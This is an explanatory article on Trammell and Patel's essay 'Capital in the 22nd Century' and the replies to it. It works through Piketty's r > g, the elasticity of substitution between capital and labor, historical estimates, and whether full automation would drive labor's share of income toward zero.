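# "Capital in the 22nd Century": Trammell and Patel's argument about AI and inequality

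## The essay, its authors and the economics it assumes

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) is an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about who will own the world's wealth once machines can do the work people now do. The title plays on *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013, English translation 2014), the French economist Thomas Piketty's history of wealth and income. Piketty warned that large fortunes can grow faster than the economy, and he proposed a global tax on capital to restrain them. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Machines have so far needed workers, they argue, which limited what owners could earn by adding more machines. Advanced AI and robotics would remove that limit.

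When the essay appeared, Trammell was a postdoctoral researcher at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. He had a doctorate from Oxford and worked mainly on the theory of what happens to an economy when machines can automate essentially all work. He has since become a senior researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, while keeping a post at Stanford. Patel is known for long interviews with AI researchers, economists and historians. In June 2026 he discussed the subject again on his podcast with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas.

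Trammell posted the essay on his newsletter on 29 December 2025 and amended it until 9 January 2026. On 3 January he added a passage "for the economists" on taxing consumption. On 6 January he lowered a figure for American wealth inequality because the report behind the original number had gone offline and he suspected the report contained an error. He added notes on timing and growth on 8 January and a definition of "full automation" on 9 January.

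The essay drew replies quickly. By 6 January a technology talk show was debating it alongside a response from the technology analyst Ben Thompson, according to TBPN Digest's *AI, inequality, and the 22nd century* (2026). Two days later, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) discussed two of its claims, that labor's share of income will go to zero and that a global capital tax is essentially the only remedy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied at length in *Dos Capital* and quoted more than a dozen other commentators. Much of the argument was about a note Patel had shared with the essay, in which the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors end up "controlling all the galaxies", though more of the essay itself is about family houses in Kansas City and pasture in Montana.

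### Capital, income and the Gini coefficient

Trammell and Patel use "capital" to mean everything productive other than human work. A barber's chair and scissors are capital, and so are factories, software and robots. Part of a country's yearly income goes to workers as wages, salaries and bonuses, and this is labor income. The rest goes to owners of capital as rent, dividends, interest and profits, and this is capital income. The labor share and the capital share are the fractions of total income that go to each group. In rich countries the capital share has historically varied between 20 and 40 percent.

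The return on capital is what a unit of capital earns its owner in a year. Roughly speaking, it equals the marginal product of capital, meaning the extra output that one more unit makes possible. The return and the capital share are tied together by simple arithmetic:

capital share = return on capital × (value of all capital ÷ yearly income)

If a country's capital is worth six years of its income and earns 5 percent a year, capital's share of income is 30 percent. Now suppose the owners save until their capital is worth twelve years of income, but the return drops to 2 percent because there are too few workers to use all the new equipment. Capital's share falls to 24 percent. If the return had dropped only to 4 percent, the share would have risen to 48 percent. Much of the dispute over the essay is about which of these cases describes an economy full of capable machines.

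Wealth is what a person owns at a given moment, minus debts, while income is what they receive over a year. Economists often measure the inequality of either with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It equals the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average amount. If the richest tenth of a population split half of all income equally, and everyone else split the other half equally, the Gini coefficient would be 0.4, close to the 0.42 that Trammell and Patel report for American incomes before redistribution. They give 0.75 for American wealth, corrected on 6 January from 0.83. The highest national figure for income they know of is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

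Wealth is more unequal than income because most income still comes from work, and about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. If nearly all income came from owning assets, those people would have almost no income before taxes and transfers.

### The argument step by step

Trammell and Patel do not number their claims, but the argument runs in this order:

1. **Machines become able to replace labor.** A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Once robots can do the hammering, extra capital stays useful however much of it there is.
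2. **The capital share rises toward one.** Returns no longer collapse as capital accumulates, so the income of owners outgrows wages until wages are a negligible part of the total.
3. **Gaps in wealth compound.** The rich tend to save more of their income and to earn higher returns, partly because many fast-growing companies are private and closed to ordinary savers.
4. **The shocks that once reset fortunes fade.** Wars have destroyed fortunes and careless heirs have spent them. AI could make the world more stable and let people control what their descendants do with an inheritance.
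5. **Only redistribution of capital caps inequality.** The essay's candidate is a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on the income from it.

Trammell and Patel apply the same reasoning to countries. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing equipment and know-how that make their underused workers more productive. If a shortage of workers no longer limits production, poor countries can no longer catch up this way, and countries stay roughly as rich or poor as their initial stock of capital makes them.

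A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, a capital share near one is not enough to make inequality grow forever. Trammell and Patel say that if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, faced the same tax rate and suffered no shocks to their wealth, income inequality would settle at some very high level. In their argument, inequality keeps growing because of lasting differences in saving and returns. A critic who thinks AI advisers will give small savers the same returns as billionaires is disputing a different part of the argument from a critic who thinks people will always pay for human nurses.

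Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion follows easily from the premises, but he complains that the essay leaves several of them unstated, including the premise that humans will still own most of the capital.

### What the essay does and does not predict

Trammell and Patel say they aim to accept what they call "Piketty's model" of inequality, suppose that AI eventually creates a world in which capital drives growth, and work out what follows. Their warning about inequality also assumes that governments do not redistribute heavily and that the rich do not become far more philanthropic than they have ever been. Despite the essay's title, they make no claim about when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do) will arrive or how long growth will last afterwards. They also do not try to combine their conclusions with everything else AGI might change.

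The argument is conditional, but Trammell and Patel plainly expect its condition to be met. The subtitle says of Piketty that "He's probably right about the future", and the text calls it hard to deny that a world of highly substitutable machines is coming. A reply showing that full automation is unlikely would not refute the conditional argument, but it would remove most of the reason to worry about it.

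Trammell added a definition of "full automation" on 9 January because the term had caused confusion. It requires that every good and service be technologically possible to automate, or have a close substitute that is, and that capital be abundant. Labor would then be unnecessary for making the things people value. Capital must be abundant because even robots that can do any job could take over at most a handful of jobs if only ten of them existed.

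Under this definition of full automation, people may still hold jobs, and wages may even be very high. High wages are compatible with a labor share heading for zero. If wages make up 70 percent of income today, and total income grows a thousandfold while total wages grow fivefold, workers as a group earn five times as much but their share of income falls to about a third of one percent. The prediction concerns the division of income, and it is consistent with rising living standards for people who work.

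The definition can be met even if consumers still see a difference between the human and machine versions of some jobs. A concert by a human pianist, for example, may always differ from one by a machine. In a note of 8 January, Trammell and Patel require only that the machine version be close enough that people do not rapidly shift their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. Whether this would hold for care, teaching or sport is an open question about tastes, which they say they hope to explore in a separate essay.

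For timing, Trammell and Patel rely on a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They report that the median estimate for machines able to automate all human work fell just after 2100, with a 25 percent chance by 2058. The survey dates from 2023, and expected timelines have shortened sharply since. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave chances of 35 to 65 percent that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The essay's economic reasoning doesn't depend on either forecast, although a shorter timeline leaves less time to build the tax system it recommends.

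### What Piketty claimed

Piketty's best-known formula is r > g, where r is the yearly rate of return on capital and g is the yearly growth rate of the economy. If a fortune earns 5 percent a year in an economy growing at 1 percent, and its owners reinvest everything, then over fifty years the fortune grows by a factor of about 11.5 and the economy by a factor of about 1.6. Relative to the economy, the fortune is then about seven times as large as it was at the start.

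In his introduction, Piketty wrote that when r exceeds g, as it did in the nineteenth century and seemed likely to do again in the twenty-first, "capitalism automatically generates arbitrary and unsustainable inequalities". Trammell and Patel summarize him as saying that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to increase indefinitely through the generations until a large war or a prodigal son resets it. The economist Morten Støstad objected to this summary, saying that Piketty did not derive endless concentration from r > g.

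Piketty's later statements support Støstad. In *Putting Distribution Back at the Center of Economics*, Piketty (2015) called the claim that r > g must make wealth inequality rise indefinitely a "common simplification" of his book. He set out his position most fully in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016), an essay for the blog Crooked Timber, where he points out that r > g is compatible with perfect equality. With a return of 5 percent and growth of 1 percent, a family needs to reinvest only a fifth of its capital income for its wealth to keep pace with the economy, and it can spend the rest. If every family owned the same amount and did this, their wealth would stay equal even if r exceeded g forever.

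In his model, inequality comes from luck and temperament. Some families split their inheritance among many children. Some invest well, others go bankrupt, and some like spending more. Because these shocks keep moving families up and down, wealth inequality converges to a finite level set by the gap between r and g.

The effect can be large. In simple simulations in which families' taste for saving varies at random, Piketty finds that widening the gap between r and g from 2 to 3 percentage points raises the inverted Pareto coefficient, a measure of concentration at the top, from 2.28 to 3.25. A coefficient of 2.28 means that people who own more than a million euros own 2.28 million on average. Taken literally, he says, the change would raise the richest 1 percent's share of wealth from 20–30 percent, as in present-day Europe or the United States, to 50–60 percent, as in Europe before the First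 World War. In *Pareto and Piketty* (2015), the Stanford economist Charles Jones, with whom Trammell works, also includes r − g in the theory of such top-heavy distributions.

In *Toward a Political and Historical Economics* (2015), Piketty also says that equations such as r > g play a "relatively modest and limited role" in his work, and he repeats the book's warning against economic determinism. He argues that inequality fell between 1910 and 1950 above all because of the wars and the policies governments adopted to cope with them, and that it rose again after 1980 largely because of political decisions about taxation and finance.

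So Støstad is right about the formula, though the misreading is somewhat understandable. The book's introduction also says that no natural, spontaneous process stops the forces of inequality from prevailing permanently. Strictly, that is compatible with inequality levelling off at a high level, but readers can easily take it to mean that inequality will rise forever.

The correction weakens Trammell and Patel's argument only to a limited extent. Piketty's model has a limit on inequality because chance keeps changing which families are rich, while theirs has no such limit because some owners keep saving more and earning more, generation after generation, with little to interrupt them. They give separate reasons for expecting this, which have to be judged on their merits. They can't rely on Piketty's authority for support, even though he did list the wealthy's access to higher returns among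 the things that might affect the gap between r and g in this century.

A second mismatch bears more directly on the first step of the argument. Trammell and Patel say Piketty believed that capital had been highly substitutable for labor for hundreds of years, a view that they and most economists reject. Piketty is more guarded in the Crooked Timber essay. He writes that capital's value relative to income and the capital share have tended to rise and fall together, and that the standard model with a single kind of good can explain this only if capital replaces labor fairly easily. But he prefers a model with several sectors, in which house prices and the bargaining power of different groups explain much of this. He wrote the essay after two years of criticism, so it may be partly a retreat. He left open whether robots and easy substitution would become important in the future, but said that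 in 2016 the capital-intensive sectors that mattered were still real estate and energy.

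## How capital accumulation divides income between owners and workers

When somebody buys a new machine, they earn more and the people who already own machines earn slightly less. The same workers now have more equipment to run, so the newest machine adds less to output than earlier ones did, and competition pulls the return on every similar machine down to that level. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with a desert where a small group owns all the oases and water is scarce and expensive. If one owner digs a new oasis, his income rises and the price of water falls a little. If all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they may have, say, ten times as much water to sell but at a twentieth of the price. As a group they then earn half as much as before, while the people who buy water are better off.

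In the economy as a whole, workers are in the position of the drinkers. Muendler (2014), in *Piketty's Capital in the Twenty-First Century under the Lens of a Simple Economic Model*, sets out the accounting. Firms add capital until one more unit yields only what it costs them, and workers get whatever output is left once the firms have paid the owners:

wage = output per worker − (return on capital × capital per worker)

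When added capital lowers the return, the income that existing owners lose goes into wages. Suppose each worker uses $100,000 of equipment that earns 6 percent a year, and an investor adds another $1,000, which lowers the return to 5.95 percent. The new equipment adds about $60 to yearly output, and the investor receives about that much. The owners of the original $100,000 receive $50 less than before, and the worker receives $50 more. Owners as a group still gain about $10. If the return had dropped to 5.9 percent, existing owners would have lost $100, and owners as a group would have lost about $40.

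### The elasticity of substitution

How fast the return falls depends on how readily producers can switch between machines and people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in capital per worker divided by the percentage change in wages relative to the cost of capital. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of capital and firms use 5 percent more capital per worker in response, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20 percent more, it is 2. An elasticity of zero means that firms use capital and workers in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

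Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, shows that when the value of capital relative to output rises by 1 percent, the capital share changes by 1 − 1/σ percent, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share falls by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 2, it rises by half a percent. Accumulation therefore shrinks the owners' share when the elasticity is below one, making capital and labor gross complements, and enlarges it when the elasticity is above one, making them gross substitutes.

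Owners' total income can grow even as their share of all income shrinks. If owners start with a third of all income, accumulation reduces their total income only when the elasticity is below two thirds. Between two thirds and one, their income grows, but more slowly than wages. As their share falls, the threshold rises toward one, so for any elasticity below one, further accumulation must at some point make owners poorer as a group. Trammell and Patel note this in a three-word footnote, "At least eventually."

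### What happens when capital grows a hundredfold

Most work on this question uses the constant-elasticity production function, which Robert Solow introduced in 1956. With K for capital, L for labor and Y for output, it is:

Y = [a × K^p + (1 − a) × L^p]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

The number a sets how much capital matters at the start. If firms pay for capital and labor according to what each adds to output, then:

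capital share = a × K^p ÷ [a × K^p + (1 − a) × L^p]

In an economy with a capital share of one third, a equals one third if units are chosen so that capital, labor and output all begin at one. Capital per worker then rises to 100 times its initial level while technology stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, p is −1, so K^p falls to one hundredth and the capital share drops to 1/201, or about 0.5 percent. With an elasticity of 2, p is one half, so K^p rises to ten and the capital share climbs to 10/12, or about 83 percent.

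| After capital per worker rises 100-fold | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (33% at the start) | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| Output per worker | 1.5 times | 4.6 times | 16 times |
| Return on a unit of capital | 0.02% of its old level | 5% of its old level | 40% of its old level |
| Total income of owners | 2% of its old level | 4.6 times | 40 times |
| Wage | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | 4 times |

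With the high elasticity, the workers' share of income falls from 67 percent to 17 percent, yet their wages quadruple, because they have a sixth of an output that is sixteen times as large. With the low elasticity, workers take 99.5 percent of income and their wages only just double. A worker who cared only about pay would prefer the economy in which labor's share collapses. (The low-elasticity column is also unrealistic, since nobody would keep building machines while the return fell to about two ten-thousandths of its old level.)

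Wages and the labor share have also diverged in practice, though less dramatically. Rognlie calculates that a falling capital share in the corporate sectors of large rich countries added nearly half a percentage point a year to pay growth between 1950 and 1975, and that a rising one subtracted slightly more than that between 1975 and 1988. From 1948 to 2010, the effect was about 0.03 percentage points a year, so nearly all the growth in pay came from growth in output.

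The example also shows why very productive AI could raise labor's share. Trammell and Patel note that if people remained necessary for some important goods and services, AI services would become so plentiful that their share of spending would level off or fall, and demand for labor would soar. They call this the Baumol case. In what they call the Jevons case, machines stay useful however many there are. They think the economy has been in the Baumol case all along and that Piketty mistook it for the Jevons case.

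### What studies of the past have found

Economists have estimated the elasticity thousands of times, and most of the results are below one. Trammell and Patel rely on *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which collects 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. The estimates vary widely, mainly because researchers make different assumptions about how technology changes. After adjusting for such choices, Knoblach and colleagues put the long-run elasticity for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87 and reject a value of one throughout.

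That range may be too high. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, gathered 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favor large and statistically significant results. Imprecise studies tended to report larger elasticities, whereas without such bias their errors should fall equally often in both directions. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to the methods they consider best lowered it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6. They acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective, but the correction for publication bias doesn't depend on it.

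Pooling studies can't remove an error that most of them share. A likely one comes from new technology, which can make firms want more capital per worker while wages are rising, so national trends alone can't be used to tell how firms respond to prices. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, avoided this problem by using census records of individual American factories to compare plants in high-wage and low-wage areas. They used wage differences that come from things like a pleasant climate, which attracts workers but has little to do with how a factory operates. The elasticity within a plant was roughly 0.3 to 0.5. When wages rise, plants that use a lot of machinery also gain customers from plants that use a lot of labor, which accounts for about a third of all substitution. Including this shift gives an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. Allowing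 for changes in the available technology as well moved the figure closer to one, but it stayed below one.

The study provides little evidence about services, where most people work. Solow, in his 2015 comment on Rognlie's paper, pointed out another effect that factory data can miss. When returns fall, goods that take a lot of capital to make become cheaper, and consumers may buy more of them. He had no idea how large this effect was, but saw no theoretical reason why it should be negligible.

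Trammell and Patel cite Samuel Bentolila and Gilles Saint-Paul as finding that, among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. The study's evidence is less direct than this description suggests. The 1999 working paper, *Explaining Movements in the Labor Share*, follows 14 industries in 14 rich countries from 1973 to 1993; the version published in 2003 covers 13 industries in 12 countries. Bentolila and Saint-Paul show that if firms pay workers their marginal product and technology improves only by making labor more effective, each ratio of capital to output corresponds to exactly one labor share. They find a link between the two in the data, but oil prices, union bargaining and the cost of hiring and firing also move the labor share. Because they let the effect of capital differ by industry, their results don't reduce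 to a single elasticity for the economy. The results are good evidence that accumulation affects the split of income, but weaker evidence for any particular size of that effect.

Rognlie adds a correction that makes Piketty's position harder to defend. Nearly all published elasticities are for gross output, which includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment, but owners can only get richer from what remains after depreciation. If equipment loses 5 percent of its value a year and its gross return falls by a fifth, from 10 to 8 percent, its net return falls by two fifths, from 5 to 3 percent. Returns to capital therefore diminish faster in net terms. Using American figures for 2013, Rognlie estimates that the net elasticity is about 0.74 times the gross one. Of 31 sources in an earlier survey, 26 had reported a gross elasticity below one. After conversion to net elasticities, only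 two were above one.

Rognlie applies the same reasoning to the gap between the return on capital and the growth rate (r − g). Piketty expected slower growth to widen this gap, but slower growth also raises capital relative to income, which lowers the return. With a return of 7.5 percent and growth of 2.5 percent, Rognlie calculates that the gap would widen only if the net elasticity exceeded 3. That corresponds to a gross elasticity of about 4, which is higher than any of the 31 sources reported.

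Most of the evidence on machines and workers in the twentieth century supports Trammell and Patel, but their forecast doesn't depend on it. If the elasticity had always been above one, accumulation would already have been raising the capital share, and automation would only speed that up. They dwell on the history because the more wrong Piketty was about the past, the more will change once his assumption becomes true. The old estimates can't rule that out, because they measure how well looms, lathes and office computers replaced people.

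### Britain, France and the price of housing

Piketty's evidence comes mostly from Britain and France. In the middle of the twentieth century, both countries had less capital relative to output than they had before or have now. If capital and labor were gross complements, scarcer capital should have earned a larger share of income, but its share dipped. Piketty used figures like these to arrive at an elasticity between 1.3 and 1.6. Trammell and Patel say this is his only evidence for the assumption, and they offer several other explanations for it.

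One explanation is that the wars destroyed machines but not the knowledge of how to use them. If each worker can use at most ten machines and bombing leaves five per worker, the country can double its stock before the return on capital starts to fall, so capital and its share of income can rise together during the rebuilding. Trammell and Patel call their version of this explanation speculative. They also mention that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that consumers may have shifted between goods that need a lot of capital and goods that need little.

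Their last explanation, from Rognlie, has the most data behind it. He separated income from housing, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, from all other capital income. The figures below are shares of private income after depreciation.

| | 1950s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| France: housing | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| France: other capital | 21.3% | 18.0% |
| Britain: housing | 1.2% | 7.3% |
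| Britain: other capital | 27.2% | 23.4% |
| United States: housing | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| United States: other capital | 22.0% | 19.4% |

In all three countries, housing accounts for the entire increase in the capital share. Rognlie's explanation is the reverse of the desert example. Land grew scarcer and building grew more expensive, but people still needed somewhere to live, so rents rose more than enough to offset the smaller quantity of housing. Owners gained because housing was scarce, whereas in Piketty's account they gain because capital is abundant. Solow agreed that housing doesn't belong in an estimate of how well machines replace workers, and said that people buy much of it as a store of value.

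These figures begin after the Second World War, so they can be used to test Piketty's account of the recovery but not to explain the earlier fall from the high levels of 1914. Trammell and Patel also credit Rognlie with showing that, outside housing, the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions in Britain and France. They cite an earlier version of his work, from 2014, but in the published paper he compares the value of capital with its income in detail only for the United States.

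### Estimates above one

In 2014 the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman used differences between countries in the price of capital goods to estimate an elasticity of 1.25, the most influential high estimate since Piketty's. They argue that as computers and other equipment became cheaper, firms bought more of them in place of labor, and the labor share fell around the world.

Rognlie makes two objections. First, their data begin in 1975, around the postwar low point of the capital share in rich countries, so they show the later rise but not the similar-sized fall before it. Second, if firms had been replacing workers with equipment on a large scale, the value of equipment relative to income should have risen along with the capital share. In American corporations it did roughly the opposite, growing in the 1970s and 1980s and then drifting down. The capital share moved instead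 with income beyond the normal cost of capital, which Rognlie calls pure profit and attributes to firms charging more than their costs.

Karabarbounis and Neiman answered that cheaper equipment could still have lowered the labor share relative to what it would otherwise have been. Rognlie accepts the logic, but observes that some unidentified force must then have cancelled the effect, and that another must have produced the actual fall in the labor share. Gechert and colleagues report that Andrew Glover and Jacob Short traced the elasticity estimate itself to statistical biases. In their own collection of estimates, Gechert and colleagues find that comparisons between countries tend to give higher elasticities than comparisons between industries.

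Solow found two results of Rognlie's measure of pure profit implausible. The measure averages about zero over the postwar period, and it implies that American companies needed a return of around 13 percent a year when, he noted, households were willing to lend at 4 or 5 percent. Solow suspected that monopoly profits were large and that some of them were hidden in pay, especially executive pay. If so, wages and profits are a poor measure of what labor and capital add to production, and any elasticity estimated from them is less certain than it looks.

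Rognlie reviewed studies of particular kinds of capital, one of which put the elasticity at 0.93 for equipment and 0.28 for buildings. Estimates based on investment in computers went as high as 1.58. The average for all capital can therefore be well below one while computers, the kind of capital most like AI, are already a gross substitute for labor.

### Labor-saving innovation and steady growth

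Trammell and Patel also argue that labor is probably what limits production, because inventors concentrate on improving it. They say most innovation makes labor, rather than capital, more effective. Inventors would have less reason to do this if capital were plentiful and could do the same job as labor. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that do the same job, for example, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better, so inventors would concentrate on the robots.

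The same reasoning explains why the capital share has been fairly stable. With an elasticity below one, accumulation alone lowers the share, while innovations that let each worker do the work of more people raise it again by giving the extra machines more to do. If the two effects balance, the share stays roughly constant. Trammell and Patel say that centuries of stability would be a coincidence if the elasticity were well above one.

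This is persuasive up to a point, but it adds less independent evidence than it seems to. Nobody directly observes how much an innovation has raised the productivity of labor and how much that of capital. Researchers usually infer it from the same records of output, wages and investment that they use to estimate the elasticity. *Factor substitution and factor augmenting technical progress in the US*, which covers 1953 to 1998, estimates both from a single set of equations and finds an elasticity significantly below one. An elasticity of one would also produce stable shares.

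Innovation of this kind can lower labor's share of income even when capital and labor are not easily substituted, so a falling labor share doesn't by itself show that they have become gross substitutes. In American manufacturing, labor's share has dropped by more than 15 percentage points over several decades. Oberfield and Raval attribute a fall of 20 points between 1970 and 2010 to changes in technology, including automation, and to other shifts in demand away from labor, such as offshoring. Changes in the relative cost of capital and labor offset part of that fall. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was 0.5 to 0.7 during this period.

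The last historical argument concerns growth. If labor were not holding production back, capital could keep producing more capital, like a robot factory that builds robot factories. Suppose each unit of capital yields 0.3 units of output a year, owners reinvest a fifth of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. The economy then grows by 1 percent a year. A one-time improvement that raises the yield to 0.45 would permanently raise growth to 4 percent. Two centuries of inventions would then have made growth accelerate repeatedly, but Trammell and Patel point out that growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady.

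This rules out a past in which capital could do without labor, but not the elasticity that Piketty proposed. In the production function above, with an elasticity of 1.6 and a starting capital share of one third, the gross return would fall toward about a sixth of its initial level as capital accumulated. A return of 12 percent would fall toward 2 percent, too little to replace machines as they wore out, so growth would still depend on new technology. The direct estimates are therefore a better argument against Piketty.

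### The American labor share in 2026

If AI had already turned capital into a gross substitute for labor across the economy, and firms were buying a great deal of that capital, labor's share of income should be falling. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken finds no decline from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. By his measure, labor's share in private business outside farming had fallen earlier, from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022.

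Prakken's result depends on how he treats sales taxes and customs duties, which are part of the price customers pay but go to neither workers nor owners. He subtracts them before calculating labor's share, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official series, leaves them in. If a business sector produces $100 of output, pays workers $56 and pays $8 in these taxes, labor's share is 56 percent of the total but 61 percent of the $92 that workers and owners divide between them. Customs duties have risen sharply in recent years, so labor's share can fall in the official series even when the split between workers and owners hasn't changed. Trammell and Patel mention a capital share as high as 44 percent for American nonfarm business, which would leave labor with 56 percent. They add that the capital share for the whole economy is lower and has risen less.

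Other accounting choices matter as much. A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on a van and tools, and no record separates the two. The official method assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees, which probably exaggerates the fall in the labor share. Equitable Growth's *Labor's share lost?* notes, however, that researchers who corrected for this still found a decline. Depreciation makes a larger difference. Rognlie puts the American capital share in 2013, excluding land and pure profit, at 34.5 percent before depreciation and 25.6 percent after it. The gap is widest for assets that go out of date quickly, such as software. A company that relies on short-lived programs can have a very high gross capital share while most of the lasting gain goes to the engineers who keep rewriting them. AI systems also go out of date quickly,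 so a rise in the gross capital share could overstate how much their owners are gaining.

Prakken considers a falling labor share the surest sign that businesses have adopted AI agents, and he thinks this sign could still appear even though it hasn't yet. Losses in the most exposed industries may not show up in national figures, the effects of the current investment boom may take longer to arrive, and statisticians may revise the data.

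## Whether labor's share would fall all the way to zero

Albrecht's main point in his reply of 8 January 2026 is that capital's share of income could rise for decades without reaching 100 percent. He finds it plausible that AI will make machines easier to substitute for workers and that capital's share will then rise from 30 percent to 40 or even 70 percent. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising until almost nothing is left for labor. Albrecht thinks that could happen only if capital and labor become perfect substitutes, so that people have no advantage at any task, or if the stock of capital grows without bound while workers keep earning something.

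He examines the second possibility with a supply and demand diagram for capital, holding the number of workers fixed. The horizontal axis shows how much capital exists, and the vertical axis shows its yearly return. The demand curve is what firms will pay to use one more machine. It slopes down, because consumers value the trillionth semiconductor less than the first. The supply curve is the return savers insist on before they will put off spending. Albrecht draws it flat in the long run, at 3 to 5 percent a year after depreciation. At any higher return people go on saving, and at any lower one they spend instead. Where the curves cross, investment only replaces what wears out, and capital stops growing. (He admits that the supply curve could slope down if people became more patient as they became richer, which would let capital keep growing at lower returns.)

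In his Scenario A, which describes the past, the demand curve falls steeply and capital's share stays around 30 to 40 percent. In Scenario B, machines replace workers easily, so the demand curve is flatter and crosses the supply curve much further out. Capital's share settles at perhaps 50 to 70 percent, and wages remain a large part of income. In Scenario C, the demand curve never comes down to the supply curve, so capital grows forever and labor's share falls toward zero.

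Albrecht complains that the essay jumps straight from easy substitution to Scenario C. Trammell and Patel do acknowledge in a footnote that capital must be able to grow exponentially on its own. They expect interest rates many times higher than 5 percent after full automation, but offer no calculation to support this.

### Perfect substitutes

The first way Albrecht says labor's share could reach zero doesn't work as he describes it. He writes that if capital and labor were perfect substitutes, labor would become worthless however much capital existed. Perfect substitution means that output is a × K + b × L, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and each machine adds a and each worker adds b. The wage is then b however many machines there are. Labor's share is b × L ÷ (a × K + b × L), which shrinks only as capital grows.

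Suppose a thousand workers each produce and earn $50,000 a year. If robots produce another $50 million, labor's share is one half. If robots produce $4.95 billion, labor's share is 1 percent, but each worker still earns $50,000. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, get the same result.

Albrecht reasons that firms would drop all their workers as soon as a robot could do the job 1 percent more cheaply. But a 1 percent pay cut would make the workers competitive again, unless the law or the cost of living prevented it. If a robot could do any job but cost more than its work was worth, nobody would build it, and labor's share would stay where it was. So in this model, however well capital can substitute for labor, labor's share can approach zero only if capital keeps growing.

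### How high the return must stay

Capital keeps growing only if the next machine always earns more than depreciation plus savers' impatience. With an elasticity of substitution of one or less, the return falls toward zero as capital accumulates, so growth without new technology must eventually stop. With an elasticity above one, the return has a floor. In the constant-elasticity production function, the return is proportional to (Y/K)^(1/σ), and capital's share equals the return times K/Y. Combining the two gives:

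return = starting return × (starting capital share ÷ current capital share)^(1/(σ − 1))

Capital's share can't exceed one, so the return can't fall below:

floor = starting return × (starting capital share)^(1/(σ − 1))

With an elasticity of substitution of 2 and a starting capital share of one third, the return on capital can't fall below a third of its starting level. If depreciation and impatience together equal half the starting return, accumulation stops when capital's share reaches two thirds (Scenario B). By then each worker has sixteen times as much capital as at the start and earns twice the original wage. If depreciation and impatience together equal less than a third of the starting return, capital never stops growing.

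Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value a year. Adding 3 percent for impatience gives a hurdle of 33 percent. The table compares this with a hurdle of 10 percent, which is closer to the historical figure for ordinary equipment.

| Elasticity | Floor, as a share of the starting return | Starting return needed for a 33% hurdle | Starting return needed for a 10% hurdle |
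|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11% | 297% | 90% |
| 2 | 33% | 99% | 30% |
| 3 | 58% | 57% | 17% |
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 13% |
| Perfect substitutes | 100% | 33% | 10% |

If capital is worth three years of income and receives a third of it, its return before depreciation is about 11 percent. That clears only the lower hurdle, and only if capital and labor are perfect substitutes. Albrecht is therefore right that easier substitution wouldn't be enough by itself, and that machines would also have to earn much more per dollar than they do now. But he goes too far in calling the zero-labor economy a "knife-edge". That term usually means a result that holds only at one exact value, whereas any return above the figures in the table would be enough here.

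### Obsolescence and better machines

Most of Albrecht's 33 percent comes from obsolescence. He puts physical wear at about 5 percent a year and says competition from next year's models could add another 20 to 30. He argues that the rapid progress that makes machines better at replacing people also makes last year's machines lose value. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, depreciate by 30 percent a year, but they use it to argue that investors could quickly move capital between countries.

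But that progress also raises the return on new machines, so obsolescence can delay investment but is unlikely to stop it permanently. Suppose a chip costs $100 and earns $20 a year, and the price of an equally good chip falls by 25 percent a year. A buyer needs a return of about 33 percent, 25 percent to cover the chip's loss of value and 8 percent that would be needed even without obsolescence. The chip returns only 20 percent now. A year later, an equally good chip costs $75 and returns 27 percent, and the year after that the return is 36 percent, which is enough. The return keeps rising while the required return stays the same. If progress stopped, the required return would drop to about 8 percent, which the chip would already exceed.

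This example assumes that the chip keeps earning $20. If cheap computing became so plentiful that a chip's earnings also fell by 25 percent a year, the return would stay at 20 percent, below the hurdle. This has happened in computing before. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Trammell offered a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. Patel replied that AI may have changed this. He said that an H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. The rent of one chip during an investment boom isn't strong evidence about the long run, but it suggests that a loss of 30 percent a year is far from certain.

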